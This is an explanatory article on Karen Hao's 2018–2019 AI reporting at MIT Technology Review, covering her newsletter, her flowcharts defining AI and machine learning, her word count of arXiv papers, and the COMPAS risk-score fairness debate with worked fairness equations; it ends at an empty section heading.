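# Karen Hao's AI reporting at MIT Technology Review, 2018–2019

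## Karen Hao's move to AI reporting and The Algorithm newsletter

Karen Hao is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI). She studied mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and worked at a startup in San Francisco. In 2018 she joined MIT Technology Review, a magazine that MIT owns, where she covered AI and wrote an AI newsletter, The Algorithm. Her work from 2018 and 2019 includes two flowcharts for deciding what counts as AI, a study of 16,625 research papers, several articles on biased algorithms, and a June 2019 report on the carbon emissions from training language models. She became senior AI editor, left for The Wall Street Journal in 2022, and in 2025 published *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI.

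### From a failed startup to the tech desk

Hao wanted to work on climate change. She graduated from MIT in 2015 with an engineering degree and a minor in energy studies, then became an application engineer at Flux, the first startup to spin out of Google X, Google's laboratory for ambitious long-range projects. Flux's engineers wanted to use technology to steer architects and developers toward more sustainable buildings and cities, and she thought the technology was ideally suited to the problem. In *Peeling Back the PR*, an interview with Reboot, she said that the company "failed spectacularly" and that the failure made her question whether she belonged in the industry. She did not think venture capital suited problems that take as long to solve as climate change.

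WiDS Worldwide's *Covering AI and ethics washing in the tech industry with Karen Hao* (2021) summarises a talk in which she made a related complaint. Her colleagues were clever and cared about social change, but she found no incentives or pathways that would let them bring it about. She added that people inside a technology company often fail to see how their work affects others. Both accounts date from after she published her nine-month investigation of Facebook's responsible-AI team in March 2021, so hindsight may have sharpened them. It is clear enough, though, that after the startup collapsed she looked for a line of work that depended less on profit.

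That left government, nonprofits and journalism, and she had no background in any of them. She took day trips to the journalism schools at Stanford and Berkeley and sat in on classes. Then she searched MIT's alumni database for everyone who had ever worked as a journalist, found around 50 over a span of 70 years, and wrote to all of them. Perhaps 15 replied. They advised her either to go to graduate school, which she couldn't afford, or to write until somebody hired her. She learned to write an article in an online class, shopped it around, and used it to get an unpaid internship at the magazine of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation. She then got a fellowship, and later a staff job.

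Hao had hoped to report on the environment, but in 2016 editors hiring technology reporters saw her résumé and offered her the tech desk. She told Reboot that she took her first technology reporting job "pretty begrudgingly". She changed her mind when she found that she could read technical papers and question engineers about how their systems worked, and that her friends in the industry could tell her whom to call. Years later, she gave a broader reason for staying with AI, quoted in The Lawrentian's *Meet Karen* (2025): it "intersects with anything and everything".

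From 2017 she worked at Quartz, a business news site, as both a technology reporter and a data scientist. She covered the future of cities, helped build a chatbot based on the television series *Westworld* and prototyped machine-learning models, according to Goethe-Institut's *Karen Hao*. The modelling was the most relevant to her later reporting, because it gave her some first-hand experience of the work she would explain to readers. Hao has described it as weeks of trying different data and algorithms, and rerunning the program until it gave the result she wanted. She was a data scientist only "very briefly", in her own words.

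### The terms of the subject

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts to fit data. *Training* is the computation that adjusts them. In *machine learning*, programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a person. *Deep learning* is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a web of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. *Natural-language processing*, or NLP, is the branch of AI that handles human language.

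Hao explained some of this herself in *Karen Hao on how to train your AI*, a July 2019 interview with Walt Hickey for his newsletter Numlock News. She described AI as an umbrella that covers machine learning, a set of statistical methods that are good at finding patterns in large quantities of data. She said most people encounter machine learning in the order of Facebook posts, Google's search rankings and recommendations from Netflix or Spotify, and that other kinds of AI seldom get into consumer products. That last claim goes a little too far, since the route search in a navigation app is a classic AI technique that need not learn from data, but her description is a good guide to what most people were hearing called AI in 2019.

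To explain training, Hao described a researcher running a spreadsheet with millions of rows through an algorithm on rented servers that may be thousands of miles away. She explained well where the work happens but left out how the model learns. After each batch of rows, the computer measures how far the model's output was from the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

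She also explained two techniques that laboratories were excited about. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trying actions at random, gaining points when it moves toward a goal and losing them when it moves away. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the method to build AlphaGo, which beat the best human player of the board game Go. *Generative adversarial networks*, or GANs, are pairs of neural networks in which one produces fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. Hao pointed to GANs as the source of deepfakes, synthetic images and videos that pass for real.

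### The Algorithm

*The Algorithm* was running by 11 January 2018, when the newsletter directory InboxReads listed it. The entry describes a weekly email of news and views on AI and names MIT Technology Review as the publisher, but no individual writer. Hao was still at Quartz for part of that year, so she may well have taken over an existing newsletter.

How often the newsletter appeared is also a little uncertain. MarketMuse's *Marketing AI Profile*, from about 2019, calls it semi-weekly, which strictly means twice a week. Later profiles call it weekly, and by December 2020 MIT Technology Review's *Newsletter Preferences* listed only Friday. Hao most likely sent two issues a week around 2019 and later cut back to one, but the only source for the twice-weekly schedule is MarketMuse, a marketing-software company, and people do use "semi-weekly" loosely. The price changed too. *What is AI*,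 Hao's reading list for newcomers, invites readers to sign up for the free newsletter, but the December 2020 sign-up form marks it as exclusive to subscribers.

The form for The Algorithm carries the slogan "Artificial intelligence, demystified". MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao*, her staff biography from spring 2020, describes a newsletter that examines the latest AI news and research. It lists her beat as the ethics and social impact of AI, along with its uses for social good.

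The Algorithm was nominated for a 2019 Webby Award, a prize for work on the internet. The awards' own archive entry, The Webby Awards' *The Algorithm* (2019), lists it as a nominee among email newsletters, with MIT Technology Review as the entrant and Hao, as reporter, the only person credited. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Karen Hao* also mentions only a nomination in 2019. On her own website, however, Hao writes that the Webby Awards named it one of the best newsletters of 2018, and the Goethe-Institut repeats this. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, gives the same honour but dates it to 2019. "Named one of the best" overstates a nomination, and the year 2018 is a mistake unless it refers to when she wrote the issues that the magazine entered.

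To keep up with the research she wrote about every week, Hao began by reading five or ten papers a week and then telephoning leading researchers. She told Reboot that this helped her resist publicity, because if a startup's founders announced that they would "solve" AGI in two years, she knew that most researchers disagreed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Company representatives sometimes spoke more frankly once they noticed how much she understood. The pace also wore on her, and after a week's holiday she could feel that she had missed an entire shift in the industry.

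Hao chose her subjects for personal reasons. She looked for stories about how the culture of the technology industry shapes its products and how those products affect people, and she asked herself whether anyone else could write a given story if she did not. She does not regard herself as neutral. "There's an argument behind the things that I write", she told Reboot, though she insisted that she tries to be fair to the people she criticises. Her articles from these years are best read as explanations that also make an argument. Part of that argument goes back to her education at MIT, where, she recalled, she never had to take an ethics class and students treated the compulsory humanities courses as a joke.

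### The dangers she put before readers

On 7 January 2019 MIT Technology Review published a list of "six real AI dangers" for the year ahead, under a headline that began "Never mind killer robots". Hao shared the byline with Will Knight, the magazine's senior editor for AI, who had worked there since 2008, so the piece does not represent her views alone. The summary under the headline pointed to a string of controversies in 2018 that had exposed "a darker (and dumber) side" of the technology. The word "dumber" reflects the view that AI's dangers come from systems already in use that work badly or are used badly, rather than from machines with hostile plans.

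That holds up well as advice about where a reader should look in January 2019, because the controversies had already happened and somebody could act on them. It is less convincing as a ranking of dangers than the headline suggests. Harms that have already occurred are better documented, but that doesn't show how large a later harm might be or how long it would take to prepare for it. "Killer robots" is also an easy target, since people who worry about highly capable AI mostly worry about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, which they could do without a robot body.

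Hao also covered longer-term concerns about AI. Three days after the list came out, she reported on a survey of Americans under the headline "Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it". According to the survey, the public thought human-level AI was likely to do more harm than good. On 18 January she moved from public opinion about the danger closer to the problem itself, with an article on the idea that a sense of uncertainty might make algorithms more ethical. The article started from the difficulty that algorithms are best at pursuing a single mathematical objective, while people often want several things that they cannot have all at once. This difficulty affects modest software today and also underlies many arguments about much more powerful systems.

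Between 7 January and 4 February 2019, Hao had bylines on at least eight articles, including the count of research papers, a piece on the algorithms that courts use to assess defendants, an explanation of how bias gets into AI, and three charts on how China's AI industry depends on Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

In December 2018, Hao wrote about an attempt to make a neural network invent plots for Christmas films. It took a lot of work, and the results were mostly comical. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a research laboratory little known outside the field, announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs. Hao wrote an explainer about it that month.

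OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might follow. The computer then calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that actually followed. If that word was "rain", a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, while a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. To write, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

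Nobody had to label the text by hand, which is why OpenAI called the model unsupervised. The model could also answer questions, summarise and translate at a rudimentary level without separate training for each task. Web pages contain questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so a program that learns to predict such text well also partly learns to do those tasks.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and released a much smaller one as an experiment in responsible disclosure. It was worried about propaganda, and in MIT Technology Review's news story *An AI tool auto-generates fake news, bogus tweets, and plenty of gibberish*, Jack Clark of OpenAI estimated that the technology would be mature enough for people to use for disinformation in one or two years. This danger comes from people misusing AI, so it is much closer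 to the six dangers of January than to a machine escaping control. Talking to Hickey that summer, Hao stressed how large a model had to be to produce "somewhat cohesive sentences". She was also thinking about energy by then, after her carbon report in June.

Hao remained interested in fakery throughout the year. Her reading list for newcomers has twenty articles, including her own pieces and others. Six are about deepfakes, more than any other theme, and four are about bias. The killer-robots article appears under "Other challenges".

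In December, Hao (2019) reviewed the year's harms in *In 2020, let’s stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something*, which criticized companies that advertise their ethics and change little. She named deepfakes, which people were using to target women and which eroded trust in evidence; the climate impact of deep learning; and the often brutal conditions of the hidden workers who moderate content, label data and transcribe recordings. She also described resistance that year. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had banned public use of face recognition, and employees at Microsoft, Google and Salesforce had objected to their companies' part in tracking migrants and in drone surveillance. The harms she listed were already under way, and for most of them she could point to people who were trying to address them.

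Hao's next large subject was OpenAI, whose founders had been thinking about the distant prospect of human-level AI from the start. The magazine published her profile of the company in February 2020, and she describes herself as the first journalist to profile it.

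## Explaining machine learning with two flowcharts and a count of 16,625 papers

On 10 November 2018 the magazine published Hao's "What is AI?", a short article explaining what counts as AI, with a flowchart she had drawn on the back of an envelope. A flowchart on machine learning followed a week later. In January 2019 she measured the field by counting words in 16,625 research papers.

### The envelope

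In her text, which the Telegram channel AI Programming reposted, Hao complained that the term "often gets mangled to include any kind of algorithm". She blamed Silicon Valley, and Mark Zuckerberg in particular, for inflating what AI can do.

To use the chart, a reader thinks of a machine and decides whether it can see, hear, read, move or reason. A yes leads to a harder question. A device that can see counts as AI only if it can also identify what it sees; otherwise it is just a camera. If the machine can reason, the next questions are whether it looks for patterns in massive amounts of data and whether it uses those patterns to make decisions.

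Netflix's recommendations, one of Hao's examples, follow the reasoning branch. The software searches the viewing records of many subscribers for patterns, such as that people who finish one crime series tend to start another, and uses them to choose what to show. The answers to the branch's two questions are both yes, so this is machine learning and therefore AI. If an analyst ran the same statistics and only printed them in a report, the last answer would be no, and the program would just be doing math.

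The requirement for massive data is the most disputable part. The Aalto University course page *AI and Generative Models* presents students with a short list of rules for tic-tac-toe (start in a corner, win if you can, block if you must) and the question of whether a program that follows them is AI. By Hao's chart it isn't, because it doesn't learn from data. But the chart would also exclude Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching through possible moves. Most histories of AI include Deep Blue. Hao wrote that programs people once considered AI may no longer qualify, so her chart is best read as a guide to how people used the word in 2018.

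A looser test would cover too much. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* recounts how a Dutch group, ALLAI, objected to a proposed legal definition of AI as technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power, since that describes every piece of software ever written. A stricter test would exclude Netflix. Hao's own opening definition is stricter than her chart. It describes machines that learn, reason and act for themselves, and that handle new situations as humans and animals do, which a recommendation engine hardly does. In *Is it AI* (2018), one blogger called the chart good "but still incomplete", which seems fair.

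It still spread widely. Finch (2019), an editor at the workplace-research company Leesman, reprinted it that March and kept much of Hao's wording, but replaced her example of software that predicts from an MRI scan whether you have cancer with a Fitbit reading that shows whether your heart rate is too high. A wristband can do that without any learning, by comparing your pulse with a fixed limit, so the new example may well not qualify under the chart it introduces.

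Australia's Digital Technologies Hub, a site for teachers, lists Hao's article among its resources. In October 2020 Jennifer Strong, host of the magazine's podcast *In Machines We Trust* (2020), and her team turned the chart into an eight-minute audio game, with two members of the art department among the voices. The Museum of Applied Arts (MAK) in Vienna included Hao in an exhibition about AI. Biographies of her date this to 2018, but MAK's *UNCANNY VALUES* (2019) gives the dates as 29 May to 6 October 2019. The museum lists her as a participant but doesn't identify her work. It was probably the flowchart, which she drew in 2018, and this may explain the wrong year in the biographies.

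### Three dogs

The machine-learning chart first went out in The Algorithm. In *What is machine learning?*, Hao (2018) reduced the process to "find the pattern, apply the pattern" and then divided it into three kinds, explaining each with a dog. In *supervised learning*, people label the data, so the program is like a sniffer dog that already knows the scent. In *unsupervised learning*, there are no labels, and the dog sorts objects into groups that smell alike. In *reinforcement learning*, the dog gets a treat only when it does the trick. A reader can therefore classify most systems by asking whether the data are labeled and, if not, whether the program is working toward a goal by trial and error.

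Hao's comparisons with dogs are memorable and mostly accurate. Her remark that unsupervised techniques "aren't as popular because they have less obvious applications" has aged badly. Three months later OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned from unlabelled text, and later language models have also started by learning from such text. Hao also credited machine learning's success largely to something Geoffrey Hinton invented in 1986. She meant backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Hinton published the 1986 paper on it with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, and others had found versions of the method earlier.

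Hao later identified reinforcement learning as one of the field's three big shifts, so it needs a more exact definition than points or dog treats provide. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward. The goal of training is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that maximises the expected total of future rewards. Researchers usually make later rewards count for less by defining the total as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the total.

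In Go, the reward might be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing until the game ends. The program has to work out which of a hundred or more moves contributed to the result, without labels giving the right move.

### The count

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) used papers from arXiv, an archive where researchers post their work, often before a journal has accepted it. The article uses "we" throughout, but Hao, a former Quartz data scientist, seems to have done the count herself. She wrote "I downloaded the abstracts" in that day's issue of The Algorithm, which is reproduced in *MIT Argues That The Era of Deep Learning In AI May Soon End* (Sloane, 2019).

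Hao took the abstract of every paper in the archive's "artificial intelligence" section from 1993 to 18 November 2018 and calculated how often each word appeared per 1,000 words in each year. Using a rate matters because the section grew enormously, so raw totals would have risen for nearly every word. She then looked at which of the 100 most common words had gained or lost the most. For particular techniques, she calculated the percentage of papers that mentioned each one.

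The biggest change Hao found was a move away from knowledge-based systems, programs in which people write down what they know as rules, by the early 2000s. Of the top 100 words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that fell most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that rose most. Hao explained the change by saying that the builders of such systems in the 1980s needed far too many rules before a program could do anything useful, whereas machine learning extracts the rules from data. Her explanation is reasonable, but it comes from the history of the field, since a word count can't show why a word went out of fashion. Her word "abandoned" is too strong for what the field did to the older systems.

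After that came the neural networks. Through the 1990s and 2000s they competed with several other ways of finding patterns:

- Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one thing depends on others
- support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes of examples
- evolutionary algorithms, which vary candidate solutions and keep the best
- Markov methods, which model a process whose next step depends only on its present state

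In 2012 Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, by more than 10 percentage points, and mentions of neural networks then rose sharply. Hao's chart only goes up to 40 percent, so even at their peak neural networks appeared in a minority of the section's abstracts.

Reinforcement learning rose last, in the few years before 2018. Hao measured it against mentions of any type of machine learning and traced the surge to October 2015. She wrote that DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go that month and that the effect on researchers was "immediate". She conflated two matches. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in a private match that DeepMind announced the following January. Its famous victory over Lee Sedol was in March 2016. Correcting the error moves the turning point by a few months but doesn't change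 the trend.

### A new technique every decade

The forecast came from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington whom Hao interviewed. He told her that researchers compete over ideas until "a switch flips" and everybody converges on one of them. Hao set out the sequence: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Domingos argued that the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end. He didn't claim to know what would replace it, and joked that he would like to patent the answer.

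Few people in 2011 expected deep learning to take over, and Domingos was right that nobody knew how to reproduce intelligence, which is a good reason to doubt that deep learning will be the last method to dominate. But the pattern rests on only six decades, with boundaries drawn in hindsight, and Hao's data cover barely half of them. Her data also contradict the pattern where the two overlap. She found "steady competition between all of these methods" through the 1990s and 2000s, when Bayesian networks and then support vector machines were supposed to have dominated.

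The growth of reinforcement learning doesn't support the forecast either. Reinforcement learning is a way of setting up a learning problem, and a neural network can do the learning. AlphaGo was a deep-learning system, so its success brought more deep learning into the field.

Word counts can show what researchers have been writing about, and they sometimes support a short-term forecast. But Hao reported no decline in neural networks, so extending her trends would have meant forecasting more of them. The counts are also rough, since "network" could refer to a Bayesian network. An abstract may name a specific neural design without using the words "neural network", or mention a rival method only to report outperforming it.

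Two months later, in *Predicting Research Trends From Arxiv*, Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) ranked papers on machine learning and on language by citations, adjusted to make the comparison fair, and grouped the top papers by task and method. They found that language generation dominated the language papers, while reinforcement learning and adversarial methods dominated the machine learning papers. They predicted that this would continue in the short and medium term. Their forecast was less dramatic than Hao's but much more accurate, at least on language generation and reinforcement learning.

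A more basic objection to a ten-year cycle is that no mechanism explains it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) described forces that instead help a dominant technique stay dominant. Many of deep learning's key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical only with enough data and with graphics processors, chips that engineers had developed for video games. Once the technique worked, it attracted investment, which paid for more data and computers and so improved the technique further. A rival now has to compete with both deep learning and everything that companies have built around it.

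Klinger and colleagues also measured the variety of topics in AI papers from the same archive and found that it had stagnated in recent years. Research involving private companies tended to be less varied and more influential than academic work. Their worry was nearly the opposite of Hao's forecast. They feared that deep learning might stay dominant too long, despite its faults, because nobody had kept working on the alternatives.

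### One section of the archive

Hao warned readers that the archive's papers were only a fraction of each year's research, but she didn't mention that the fraction is unrepresentative. According to *Computer Science*, the archive's guide to its own categories, the artificial-intelligence section covers expert systems, theorem proving, knowledge representation and planning. Vision, robotics, language, neural networks and machine learning, which includes reinforcement learning, have their own sections. So Hao was counting papers in a section meant largely for the kind of program that her envelope flowchart would have excluded.

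Authors can file a paper under more than one category, so the one Hao used still includes plenty of deep learning. Still, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, used seven of the archive's categories. The choice of source can also affect the results outside the archive. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted papers into 150 topics and found that journal articles more often cover fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conference papers more often cover robotics and deep learning.

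This bias probably strengthens Hao's historical findings, since neural networks overtook their rivals even in a section that favours older methods. Her dates and proportions are less certain. For example, the 2012 breakthrough was in vision, which the section excludes, so it may have taken a while to show up there.

### What happened to the forecast

The magazine's first subtitle for *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* made a stronger claim than the article. An investment blog reposted the article on the day it appeared, with a subtitle saying the study suggests that the era of deep learning "is coming to an end". The Lifeboat Foundation copied the same words. A printout from 13 April 2019 and a copy from January 2022 both have "may come to an end", so somebody softened the subtitle within eleven weeks of publication, bringing it into line with Hao's text.

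By then the stronger version of the claim had spread. Robitzki wrote in *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End*, on the technology site Futurism, that research fervour for machine learning "seems to be dying down", although Hao had found no such decline.

The 2020s have three years left, but "soon" has passed and deep learning is more dominant than ever. *CS-PaperSum* (2025), which examined papers from four large conferences, described a "paradigm shift" brought about by large pretrained transformers. A transformer is a neural network that weighs the relations between all the words in a passage, and researchers train it by backpropagation, so this was a change of design within deep learning. Counting transformers as a new technique in Domingos's cycle would mean giving up the claim that deep learning itself was on the way out.

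Hao's observation about reinforcement learning has held up much better. In *Paper Espresso*, Du and Huang (2026) tracked more than 13,300 papers over 35 months and found a mid-2025 surge in reinforcement learning for reasoning in large language models. Typically, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Du and Huang followed trending papers, which exaggerates whatever is in fashion, but Hao was also trying to measure fashion.

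The archive's *Artificial Intelligence* section, which Hao counted, had 19,667 entries for 2026 by about 10 May, more than the 16,625 papers she had collected from a 25-year period. The first paper on the list combines a large language model with tree search, a much older technique that AlphaGo also used alongside its neural networks.

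## Explaining biased algorithms and the courtroom risk-score game

In January 2019, the same week she published her count of research papers, Hao wrote about software that helps American judges decide whom to jail. On 4 February she published an explainer on how bias gets into AI. In October she and Jonathan Stray, a journalist and computer scientist, published a game in which readers try to make one of these courtroom tools fair. Like her flowcharts, the game explains an idea by having the reader make a series of decisions.

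### A number for the judge

The January article, *AI is sending people to jail* (2019), took up a discussion of *risk scores* at Data for Black Lives, a conference at the MIT Media Lab. Software uses a defendant's profile to calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely police are to arrest that person again. A judge may consult the score when deciding whether to hold someone before trial, how severe a sentence should be, or which rehabilitation services to offer. Courts had adopted such tools to reduce the number of prisoners without increasing crime. Hao reported that nearly 2.2 million adults were in prisons and jails at the end of 2016. She mistakenly placed another 4.5 million in "other correctional facilities", when they were on probation or parole.

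Her main argument was that police have long targeted poor and minority communities disproportionately, so a program that learns from crime records will tend to give people from those communities higher scores. Higher scores lead to harsher treatment, which can generate more records of the same kind for the next program to learn from. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure it or give an error rate for any tool, even though the headline ends "and getting it wrong".

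Hao also objected that the tools turn correlations into "causal scoring mechanisms". That is less convincing, because correlation is enough for a forecast. If people with low incomes are rearrested more often, income helps to predict rearrest whatever the reason. Causes matter when the judge decides what to do, since a high score can't show whether jail would reduce the risk or drug treatment would work better. Marbre Stahly-Butts, the director of Law for Black Lives, made a similar point at the conference: "We are not risks. We are needs."

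### How bias gets in, and why it stays

In *This is how AI bias really happens*, Hao described three stages at which bias can enter and argued that blaming biased training data is too simple.

Bias can enter when people frame the problem. A credit card company that wants to predict "creditworthiness" must first decide whether that means, for example, maximising profit or maximising the number of loans repaid. If subprime loans are profitable, a model built to maximise profit will recommend predatory lending, even if nobody at the company intended it.

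Data collection is the familiar source of bias in algorithms. The data may be unrepresentative, as when a face-recognition system learns from more photographs of light-skinned people than dark-skinned people, or they may accurately record existing prejudice. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, for example, dismissed female candidates because it had learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men.

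Then somebody prepares the data by choosing which attributes the model may consider, such as a borrower's age, income or number of repaid loans. Engineers can easily measure how that choice affects accuracy, but its effect on bias is much harder to see.

Hao described all this in terms of deep learning, but it applies to any model fitted to past records, including much simpler statistical ones.

She then gave four reasons why bias is hard to remove, which Biometric Update's *AI bias creep is a problem that’s hard to fix* quoted at length. Engineers may notice the harm only long after they made the choice that caused it. Their standard test also tends to miss it, because they randomly split the data into one part for training and another for testing, and both contain the same prejudice. A recruiting model that rejects women will look accurate if the recruiters in the test data rejected them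 too. Computer scientists also learn to frame problems in ways that are poorly suited to social questions. Finally, they have to define fairness mathematically, and the possible definitions conflict.

For that last problem, Hao asked whether the same proportion of Black and white people should get high scores, or whether people with the same level of risk should get the same score regardless of race. Equal proportions are hard to defend here, because a court would have to flag equal shares of both groups however much their rearrest rates differed. In the October game, she replaced equal proportions with equal error rates, a much stronger alternative to giving the same score for the same risk.

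### Moving the line

*Can you make AI fairer than a judge?* uses COMPAS, a commercial risk tool from Northpointe, now called equivant, that scores each defendant from 1 to 10. The data cover more than 7,200 people in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014. A random sample of 500 Black and white defendants appears as dots arranged by score, with filled dots for those whom police later rearrested. The reader drags a threshold line along the scale. Defendants to the right of it wait for trial in jail, and those to the left go home.

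The game starts with an imaginary case in which a line between 6 and 7 separates the filled dots from the empty ones perfectly. Then the real dots appear, and filled and empty ones overlap, so every position of the line produces errors. Hao and Stray report these errors as two percentages:

- "Needlessly jailed" is the *false positive rate*: of the people whom police do not rearrest, the share whom the score wrongly marks as high risk.
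- "Released but rearrested" is the *false negative rate*: of the people whom police do rearrest, the share whom the score marks as low risk.

Those definitions come from a footnote. The main text describes the percentages as incorrect predictions "on each side of the threshold", which would instead mean something like the share of *jailed* people whom police would not have rearrested. The two measures are easy to confuse, and the dispute over COMPAS is about the difference between them.

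The game balances the errors using a principle from the English judge William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The reader looks for a threshold at which the "released but rearrested" percentage is about ten times the "needlessly jailed" percentage. The principle applies only loosely, since Blackstone was writing about guilt for past acts, not forecasts.

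Next the game separates the defendants by race. COMPAS doesn't use race in its calculation, but at its default threshold, between 7 and 8, 16% of the Black defendants whom police do not rearrest are needlessly jailed, compared with 7% of the white ones. The reader can even out these rates by giving each group its own threshold. With the white threshold between 6 and 7 and the Black threshold between 8 and 9, the rate is roughly 9% for both, and 75% of the people whom police do rearrest have spent no time in jail. But now a white defendant with a score of 7 is jailed while a Black defendant with the same score is released. Hao and Stray point out that this also seems unfair and may violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

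So the reader has to try again with one threshold for everybody, and is then told, "There is no solution." That is true except at the two ends of the scale, where either nobody or everybody is jailed. Those two settings treat equal scores equally and give both groups the same error rates, but the score no longer affects who is jailed.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

The records and the accusation came from ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom. In *Machine Bias*, published in 2016, it argued that COMPAS treated Black defendants unfairly. Its reporters obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked whether each defendant was arrested again within two years. They counted any score above 4 as a prediction of rearrest, because COMPAS labels scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

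*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 805 of 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23% (349 of 1,488). The opposite error was more common among white defendants. Of those whom police rearrested, 48% had low scores, compared with 28% of rearrested Black defendants. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of rearrest, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, close to those in the game.

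Northpointe analysed the same data, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe argued that a score meant similar risk for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own counts support this fairly well. Among defendants with medium or high scores, police rearrested 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white. ProPublica accepted in its reply that the figure was about 60% for both groups, but maintained that the errors were unevenly distributed between them.

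Both sides counted the same false alarms but divided them by different totals. ProPublica divided by the number of people who had no new arrest, and Northpointe divided by the number of people the score had flagged.

### Two groups of 1,000

An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose police rearrest 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. In each group, the score flags 60% of the people who are rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested.

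| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 300 | 120 |
| All flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| All not rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, as Northpointe required. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica objected to. More people in group A are rearrested, so more are flagged, and the group also has more false alarms. Because it has fewer people who are not rearrested, each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

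Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of the group whom police rearrest, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom police rearrest. The score correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share with no new arrest, gives the FPR. In group A, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the FPR is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 40%. In group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.25, so the FPR is 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 10%. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs have to differ.

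In the game's data, p is 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. According to the equation and ProPublica's counts, Black defendants would have a false positive rate of about 38% even if their PPV and FNR were the same as white defendants'. ProPublica found rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The difference in rearrest rates is therefore enough to produce most of the gap.

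Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without any threshold. Their first condition is that scores must match rearrest rates within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people who score 30% are rearrested. The other two are that the average score of people who are rearrested, x, must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who are not, y. Under the first condition, a group's average score equals its rearrest rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Rearranged, p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). Since x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. The proof doesn't depend on how anybody arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a human judge who estimates risk.

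The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives the maximum penalty for a high score and the minimum for a low one. Under that rule, among people with no new arrest, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. In the invented example, with sentences of one or three years, group A's members with no new arrest would serve 0.6 years more on average. The difference in rearrest rates also doesn't excuse every feature of COMPAS. Among Broward defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

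"No solution" also makes the choice sound more all-or-nothing than it is. If a court accepts a small difference between groups in what a score means, it can bring their error rates much closer together. Chouldechova thought this might sometimes be the best option.

### Arrests, crimes and judges

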